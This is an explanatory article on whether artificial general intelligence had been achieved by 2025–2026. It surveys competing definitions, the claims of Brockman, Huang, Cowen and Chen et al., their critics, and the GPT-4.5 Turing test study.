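# Has artificial general intelligence been achieved? The evidence from benchmarks, uneven ability and reliability, 2025 to 2026

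## What AGI means and who says it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about most of the definition, including how many kinds of task a system must handle, which people it must match, how much it must do without supervision, and whether it must learn new things the way people do.

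For decades this disagreement had few practical consequences, because each AI program did one narrow task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. By the end of 2025 the leading models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at tasks most adults find easy. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told reporters that the AGI era had begun. Other specialists disagreed, based on largely the same results.

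### Models, agents and benchmarks

Each of the disputed systems is built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to work through problems in writing before answering. Predicting the next word well requires facts as well as grammar. For example, completing a sentence about the boiling point of water or the outcome of a court case requires facts about water or the law.

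An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, instead of giving one answer. An ordinary chatbot can explain how to book a tennis court, but an agent can open the booking page and reserve one. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did this in a launch video, which Fried (2026) describes in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools and a place to keep notes, which matter because most models otherwise remember nothing from one session to the next.

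A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Scores are easiest to interpret when there is a human baseline, meaning scores from people who took the same test. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. For example, a model that passes a bar exam may not be able to practise law.

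### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the whole range of human intelligence. By 2000, people used "artificial intelligence" for almost any clever software, and researchers who still had the original goal wanted another name for it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production and operations, but hardly anyone had noticed.

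Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) describes how a group of researchers chose the term as a book title. They were planning the book in 2001 and had considered "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence". Shane Legg, who had recently finished a master's degree, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email, and the group settled on it in 2002. They learned only around 2005 that Gubrud had used the term earlier. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory.

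These early users cared about generality, and did not use the term to mean "as good as a human at everything". Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise it, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". He and his colleagues expected machines to pass that level eventually and keep going.

For several years, the term AGI also had legal force. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The contract did not define the term. A second trigger, added in 2023, was a profit threshold of around $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI conditions with fixed dates, 2032 for Microsoft's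 licence and 2030 for its share of revenue. OpenAI's president spoke of the AGI era five months later, when the contract no longer depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a high bar for ability and autonomy but no separate requirement for learning, although many jobs cannot be done without it. The breadth required is unclear because economically valuable work, taken literally, includes plumbing and nursing, which would require robots. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to the measure itself because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI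 has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", to which Johnson replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a grid, the "Levels of AGI". One axis is performance, or how a system compares with people at a given task. The other is generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. The upper thresholds below follow the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

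| Level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
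| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Morris and her colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by the term. A system doesn't need a body or consciousness to qualify, but it must handle metacognitive tasks, especially learning new skills. The tasks used to judge it should have real-world value. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as a fully autonomous agent, so a highly capable system could still have little freedom to act.

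*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid has five steps for performance but only two, "narrow" and "general", for breadth. They propose five levels of generality instead. The grid also lacks a set of tasks, so two people can agree on every threshold and still place the same model on different rows. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), tries to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI would have to match.

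François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, rather than as performance. The measure depends on the system's *priors* (what it knows at the start), its *experience* (the practice it gets) and the *generalisation difficulty* (how far the test situations differ from anything in that practice). In Chollet's formula, intelligence rises with generalisation difficulty and falls with the sum of priors and experience, averaged over the tasks. A program that becomes a chess master after a hundred million games may be very skilled but not very intelligent by this measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough data. An AGI in Chollet's sense is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. This definition sets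 a high bar for learning and breadth but does not cover whether the system is useful at work.

The most recent of the four definitions dates from October 2025, when Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" that a well-educated adult has. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind many modern intelligence tests, which divides human cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. Their definition requires a lower level of ability than OpenAI's charter and does not require autonomy. But "versatility" means that a system cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at another, and one of the abilities is storing new long-term memories.

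| Definition | What a system must do | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Trials on paid projects, businesses run by AI, employment figures |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Benchmarks in many fields, with skilled people as the baseline |
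| Chollet | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | Tests in unfamiliar settings that count attempts as well as successes |
| Well-educated adult | Match such an adult across all the broad mental abilities | Test batteries that score each ability separately |

None of the four sets a maximum failure rate, which leaves much room for argument about reliability.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could draft a contract, fix a program and explain a philosophical argument without special training for any of these. It easily qualifies as an "Emerging AGI" on the Google DeepMind grid. It fails the well-educated-adult standard because it had almost no ability to store new memories, and a person with that deficit would struggle to hold down most jobs. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera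 Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and an economic definition could not be applied without data on AI replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so this is an illustration and not a measurement, but the logic is easy to check because doing well on many tasks is a different requirement from doing well in every broad ability.

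AI systems in 2025 seemed further from meeting Chollet's definition of AGI than any other. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark built around that definition. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The same comparison lists OpenAI's own figures for two agent benchmarks, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Those scores do not prove that people would do better on the same tasks, but they fall far short of showing that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter. Astra's results are therefore more impressive by Chollet's definition than by OpenAI's.

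### The claims, from 2023 to 2026

The first prominent claim came in 2023, from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. In an essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", they argued that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs general even though they were barely articulate. This is close to what the people who popularised the term had in mind. It also allows an AGI to be worse than an untrained person at most things, which is probably why the claim persuaded so few people who wanted to know when machines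 would do human work.

On April 16, 2025, the day OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that he thought it was AGI. He offered no formal definition, but suggested that readers ask the model many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. That is a fair challenge to anyone whose standard keeps rising, but a model's answers reveal little about its memory or its ability to do work that takes days.

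In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that current AI systems have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said in March that AGI had arrived. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* (2026), the host, Lex Fridman, defined AGI as an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked whether it was five or twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." He reasoned that Fridman had "said a billion, and you didn't say forever". An agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, he said, and the business might fold soon afterwards. But he added that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA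 is zero percent". His claim therefore covered one lucky product and excluded the sustained management that most listeners would associate with running a company. It was also hypothetical, since he named no agent that had done it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious around the start of April, when he put himself at "70 to 80% there", as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*. He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it would still be "jagged", superhuman at some things and poor at others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer.

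Five months later, on September 3, he closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He cited no test that the model had passed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him leaving the verdict to the reader but adding, "I think we're there." At the same briefing, he said AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether he was making a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) reproduces both remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

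Brockman explained his view at greater length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that it did not matter whether memory was stored inside the network or in a scratchpad of written notes, as long as the system could learn from its user and adapt. He said Astra had crossed a threshold for him in its ability to operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. That fits his April description, and suggests that his standard was roughly the same and that he thought the model now met it. He was less definite about the date. He said it might have been the previous model, Astra or the next one, but somewhere in there OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

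His colleagues used a different threshold. Huxiu reported that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put progress toward AGI at 80%.

On September 6, Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, and mentioned that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that this time he did not mention the billion-dollar company or any other benchmark. In response, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang plainly does, and so does Brockman. They may still be right, but their incentives are a reason to give more weight to results from outside testers than to the announcements.

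### The denials

Marcus was arguing against the approach behind LLMs before LLMs existed. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called them "deeply flawed imitators" and gave examples of elementary mistakes, such as image generators that produce five hands when the user wants three. His standard differs from all four definitions above. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* records his 2022 definition, which requires breadth and flexibility, as well as "resourcefulness and reliability" at least equal to a person's. The reliability requirement explains much of his disagreement with Brockman, who also says that the models are jagged but does not count it against them.

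Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, made a similar objection after the Astra launch. "We just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding," he told Roytburg. He had asked GPT-5.6, not Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". His experience is therefore evidence about AI in general more than about Brockman's claim.

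Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is very likely right. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, which is how Walsh understands AGI, but not the claim that it matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, since skilled adults have gaps too.

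Other critics object to how the systems learn. Joscha Bach, who like Goertzel belonged to the early AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person, have read less and learn better. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has long argued that models trained mainly on text cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the physical world. He also dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence specialised, and so a poor example of general intelligence.

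Brockman had announced on launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, credited Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark tests the ability to work out an unfamiliar environment quickly, and leaves out most of what the other three definitions require. Johnson went further and declined to give a verdict based on any test. She argues that Astra has not been shown to be AGI because there is no stable definition to judge it against, and that the field has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem".

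## The argument that general intelligence is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument that AGI has arrived. It compares AI with people instead of proposing another test. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin is a machine learning theorist, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on philosophy and AI policy. The paper is a five-page *Nature* Comment, an invited opinion piece, so most objections get a paragraph or less.

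They define general intelligence informally, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they rely instead on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

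In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. Individual human beings have general intelligence.
2. Nobody looks inside another person's head to confirm this. We infer it from how people behave, converse and solve problems, because general intelligence is the best explanation.
3. The same behaviour should count as the same evidence in a machine, unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases.
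4. The leading language models now behave this way, in more fields and often at a higher level than we require of any one person.
5. So general intelligence is the best explanation of their behaviour too.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a certain rash, fever and cough infers measles because nothing else explains all three as well. The inference can be good, but its strength depends on the rival explanations. If the doctor learns that the patient has just taken a drug that causes the same symptoms, measles becomes less likely, although the symptoms haven't changed. The most important critics object to step 3 in a similar way. They accept that the models do much of what is claimed, but say that something other than intelligence explains it in a machine.

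The evidence for step 4 comes in three tiers. The first, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two. They do not think a system needs to meet the third, because few people have, although AI has since solved some famous open problems in mathematics. The tiers are better at showing depth than breadth. For example, they would not reveal whether a system that passes every olympiad and PhD-level test can remember what happened last week.

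Chen and his colleagues also list four things that general intelligence does not require: perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own fields; universal mastery, because nobody can do every cognitive task; a humanlike design, because the brain is only one possible architecture; and superintelligence. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

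A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thought that this set a low standard whenever that suited the argument. A language model has far more data, memory and energy than any person, so the commenter compared its results to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and calling it flight. This is a good objection to treating the model as an efficient thinker, but a weaker one to saying that it can do the tasks, which is all step 4 requires.

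### The GPT-4.5 Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the experiment behind the first tier. Benjamin Bergen, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote that paper, is a different person from Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment.

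Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

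Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a 15-minute version, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

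| System | Persona prompt | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in nearly three out of four games, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This was a harder test than the version in which an interrogator talks to one witness and has no human to compare it with. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

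But the Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence. GPT-4o could write programs, yet it did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot that could do little more than follow a conversational script. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

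The persona prompt matters for the same reason. GPT-4.5's score doubled when Jones and Bergen told it to use slang, though the model was no more intelligent. They point out that every AI system needs some instructions. They also think superficial tricks alone can't get a model to pass, because it has to seem more human than half of its human rivals. But style could be enough if interrogators judge mainly by it.

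The experiment shows that a suitably instructed model can replace a stranger in a short chat. This supports the first tier as Chen and his colleagues describe it, which requires only adequate conversation. Their case for general intelligence depends much more on the expert tier.

### Does a known mechanism explain the behaviour away?

The oldest objection to the expert tier is that language models understand nothing. Critics who call them "stochastic parrots" mean that they recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on new problems. A related objection is that they have no model of the world. Chen and his colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can answer counterfactual questions (how things would turn out under other conditions). For example, a system has a model of glasses and tables in this sense if it can work out what happens to a full glass when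 someone tilts the table.

Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that this conflicts with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, which the Comment does not address. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows rules for arranging Chinese characters so well that people outside think a native speaker is replying. The person gives the right answers without understanding any of them. If Searle was right, correct answers about tilted tables do not prove understanding either. This is a real gap in the Comment, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems, because the conclusion is about intelligence, and a room that could solve new problems in physics would be remarkable whether or not anyone inside understood them.

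The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different difficulty with the example of an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would answer like an intelligent person, but only the people who had filled it in would be intelligent. This example refutes any definition of intelligence by behaviour alone, including the informal definition at the start of the Comment. It weakens the inference in step 5 less, because the table might have to be larger than the visible universe and so is not a serious rival explanation of anything a real system does. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table and says that his point is conceptual.

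His other objection is more damaging. A quick look is usually enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, he argues, it matters that engineers built the models and that the models did not grow up or go to school.

He is right that this is relevant. Developers trained the models to reproduce human writing, so human-sounding writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a stranger, and the simple version of step 3 fails. How much weaker depends on the task. Imitation is a good explanation of fluent small talk but a poor explanation of a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before, since there was no solution to imitate. Researchers can also look inside a model, much as a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open.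 One commenter on Leiter Reports cited studies of "induction heads", small circuits inside a model that help it continue patterns appearing for the first time in its input.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in *Nature*, takes Maudlin's argument further. Vannacci argues that we have no alternative to calling human behaviour intelligent, because we do not fully understand how minds produce it. In his view, we do know how language models produce theirs, and statistical prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) is a sufficient explanation. He says that establishing AGI would require cognitive behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for.

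No machine could meet that standard, because a machine's mechanism always accounts for what it does. People might not meet it either. If neuroscientists explained every human thought through the activity of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people are intelligent by definition, because we formed the concept of intelligence from them. But then the definition would settle the question about machines, and no evidence could change the answer.

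The phrase "next-token prediction" describes what developers trained the model to do and the form its output takes, but not the calculations it makes in between. Predicting the last line of a proof, for example, may take some mathematics. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify that view further.

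Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, suggests in *The Mimicry Trap* a way to tell whether a sceptic's position depends on evidence. He would ask what a system would have to do before the sceptic conceded that it was more than mimicry. The sceptic must name in advance a test that someone could run, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. Vannacci's standard does not meet these conditions. Doubts about a particular ability, such as acting independently, can meet them, and Gilestro considers several such doubts legitimate.

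Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, adds an experiment to the argument about mechanism. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. The three researchers conclude that very different processes can produce similar outputs.

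That is true, but the difference the researchers found was a difference in behaviour. They found it by looking at confidence as well as final ratings, without examining the models' internal workings. So the experiment is a good reason to demand more varied tests before crediting a system with judgement, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

They also discount the problems from Paul Erdős's list that AI had solved by early 2026, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the solutions mostly came from searching and recombining existing techniques. That view was reasonable for minor problems that specialists had neglected, but it is much harder to defend for the results that AI reached later in the year.

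### Bodies, goals, learning and mistakes

The remaining objections concern things that people have or do and language models supposedly don't. One is that the models lack a body. Chen and his colleagues reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. They add that we would also attribute intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, or to a brain in a vat.

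Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, replied that Hawking had a body and had lived in the world with it. Conner suspects that people who insist on embodiment care less about limbs than about adaptive feedback from an environment, which the Hawking example does not address. Daniel Story found a tension in the definition, because if AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve moving around and handling objects, then a disembodied alien may be intelligent without having AGI.

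The simplest fix is to restrict the claim to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind's levels do. This narrows the "almost all" in the definition, but the remaining claim is still important. A body may nevertheless help a system learn. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) lists embodiment among four ingredients, besides language, that are essential to the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. If that is correct, systems without bodies should keep falling short of such achievements. We can then judge whether the lack of a body matters from their performance, without disqualifying them in advance.

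The objection about agency is harder to answer. Chen and his colleagues admit that current models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when someone asked. An oracle that was always right would certainly be intelligent, but it would fall short of doing almost everything people do with their minds, because it would not notice that a plan was failing, decide that a different goal mattered more, or keep a project going for months. Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations, and the Comment gives little reason to reject this.

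Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity about which system is being discussed. A bare language model only produces text, but the same model in a harness can pursue a goal through many steps, as GPT-6 Astra did when it reserved a tennis court. Gilestro therefore makes his strongest claims about complete systems like this and very few about bare models. The oracle comparison no longer describes how the late-2026 agents work. Conner's objection is weaker as a result, but it still has some force because these agents mostly pursue goals that people give them.

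One objection is that children pick up concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but general intelligence includes coping with games neither master has seen. Given a week to learn a new game, the one who learned chess in a year would probably do better. The reply therefore works for skills a system already has, but fails under Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

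A model may learn slowly during training but can often pick up a new task afterwards from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This answers part of the objection, but the model loses what it learned this way when the session ends, unless the harness saves it.

Language models also hallucinate, which means they state falsehoods as fact. Chen and his colleagues say that this is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, which they often assert confidently. A Daily Nous reader objected that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions she is likely to get wrong, and would probably be right, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. That overstates the difference, since Gilestro cites evidence that models can assess their own accuracy to some extent. But the comparison with people should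 still cover when errors occur and whether there is any warning, as well as how many there are.

David Duffy, another commenter there, drew a comparison with neurological patients instead. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, forget recent conversations and fill the gaps with invented memories, but Duffy does not think such deficits mean that someone lacks general intelligence. This is the best defence of the Comment's position on hallucination. It also shows how modest the conclusion is, since most people would agree with Duffy about such patients but would not put one in charge of a company's accounts.

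### From general intelligence to AGI

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects more to the question than to the argument. Chen and his colleagues begin with general intelligence and then slip into talking about AGI. Magnus considers these different ideas because "AGI" now suggests superintelligence or the android Commander Data from *Star Trek*, although the Comment explicitly separates general intelligence from superintelligence. He also doubts that human-level intelligence is one thing. He calls it a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

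The history of the term partly supports Chen and his colleagues, since the people who popularised it cared about generality and did not think the human level was special. But Magnus is right about how people understand it now. A reader who sees "AGI has arrived" will expect more than the five steps support, even if every step is sound.

Quattrociocchi and his colleagues make the opposite historical claim, that Chen's group weakened the term. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they emphasise robustness and adapting to novelty. That definition is more demanding than a list of exam results, but it treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI. It therefore cannot show that today's systems fall short of AGI.

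### Three other ways to argue about arrival

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended a simpler position in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They said the models of the time were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input and output they handled (such as text and images), the languages they used, and their ability to take on a new task from instructions or examples. This last ability matters most because earlier AI programs lacked it.

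In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the leading language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later machines were far better, but it was already general. They thought language models could likewise invent court cases and make arithmetic mistakes and still be the first AGIs. They considered fixing every flaw a separate project, which would produce a superintelligence.

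The comparison with general-purpose computers leaves out an important difference. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, and this property is precisely defined. A language model that attempts every kind of question may still get whole classes of them wrong, however much time it is given. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related point about the *Nature* Comment. Turing had a clear idea of universality for computation, but Easwaran is not convinced that Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

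Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were more persuasive in answering their critics. They distinguished the claim that a method will not work, which a good test can refute, from the claim that a system must work in a particular way to count as generally intelligent, which no test result can refute. Vannacci's letter makes the second kind of claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also admitted that passing an exam suggests less about a model's other abilities than about a person's, because a person who passes usually has many related abilities.

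Tyler Cowen relied on his own judgment when he called o3 AGI in April 2025. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he dismissed benchmarks and wrote, "I know it when I see it." In a follow-up note, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that o3 beat people across a vast array of topics, but conceded that fairly simple questions could trick it. He did not mind if readers refused to call it AGI.

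Recognising general intelligence on sight can capture something that definitions miss. A description of o3 would have surprised most AI researchers in 2015. But this approach works best when visible features go with hidden ones, and in these models they often don't. For example, a person with o3's knowledge would also remember yesterday's conversation, but o3 may not.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd answered no in early 2026. He accepted that the models were impressively general, and expert at coding tasks of several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. But he listed things he thought they still did worse than almost all humans. They could not manage a project of more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or learn from experience over periods longer than about a week. They often failed at simple web navigation,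 and they struggled to run a vending machine when someone was trying to scam them.

Some people argue that the underlying intelligence already exists and only needs better software around it. Todd thought that some of the gaps were in raw skill. He also argued that even if better software could close all of them, general intelligence would not be here until someone had built the complete system.

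He also thought that calling existing systems AGI was "rhetorically deflationary". People care about AGI because a system that could do almost everything a person can would be less like a tool and more like a huge addition to the workforce. It could speed up science, including AI research itself, and perhaps cause explosive growth or leave humans disempowered. If people hear that AGI is already here while life stays much the same, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and ignore warnings about what comes next. Cowen illustrated this worry when he wrote in his post that AGI was "not much of a social event per se" and that he did not expect securities prices to move significantly.

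Todd gives a good reason to use the word carefully, but not evidence about what the systems can do. If they met the usual definitions, the claim would be true however badly people reacted to it. Chen and his colleagues also have a reasonable reply, which is that speed, efficiency and profitability may result from general intelligence but are not part of it. A person can be brilliant, for example, without ever holding a job. The two sides could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the label, because Todd wants it to mark the point when society changes.

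### Generality or level

Better models since February 2026 have strengthened step 4 and shortened Todd's list. Web navigation, for instance, is a weaker example now that Astra is skilled with a screen and mouse. The newer models have not settled what a failure means, and they have had much less effect on the dispute over step 3, because Maudlin's background evidence concerns how the systems came to exist.

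Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that a failure lowers a system's level but doesn't make it less general. Chen and his colleagues can't argue this as easily, because they require depth as well as breadth, but they can still excuse many failures because no human can do everything. Todd would not call a system AGI if it does worse than almost all humans at several important things.

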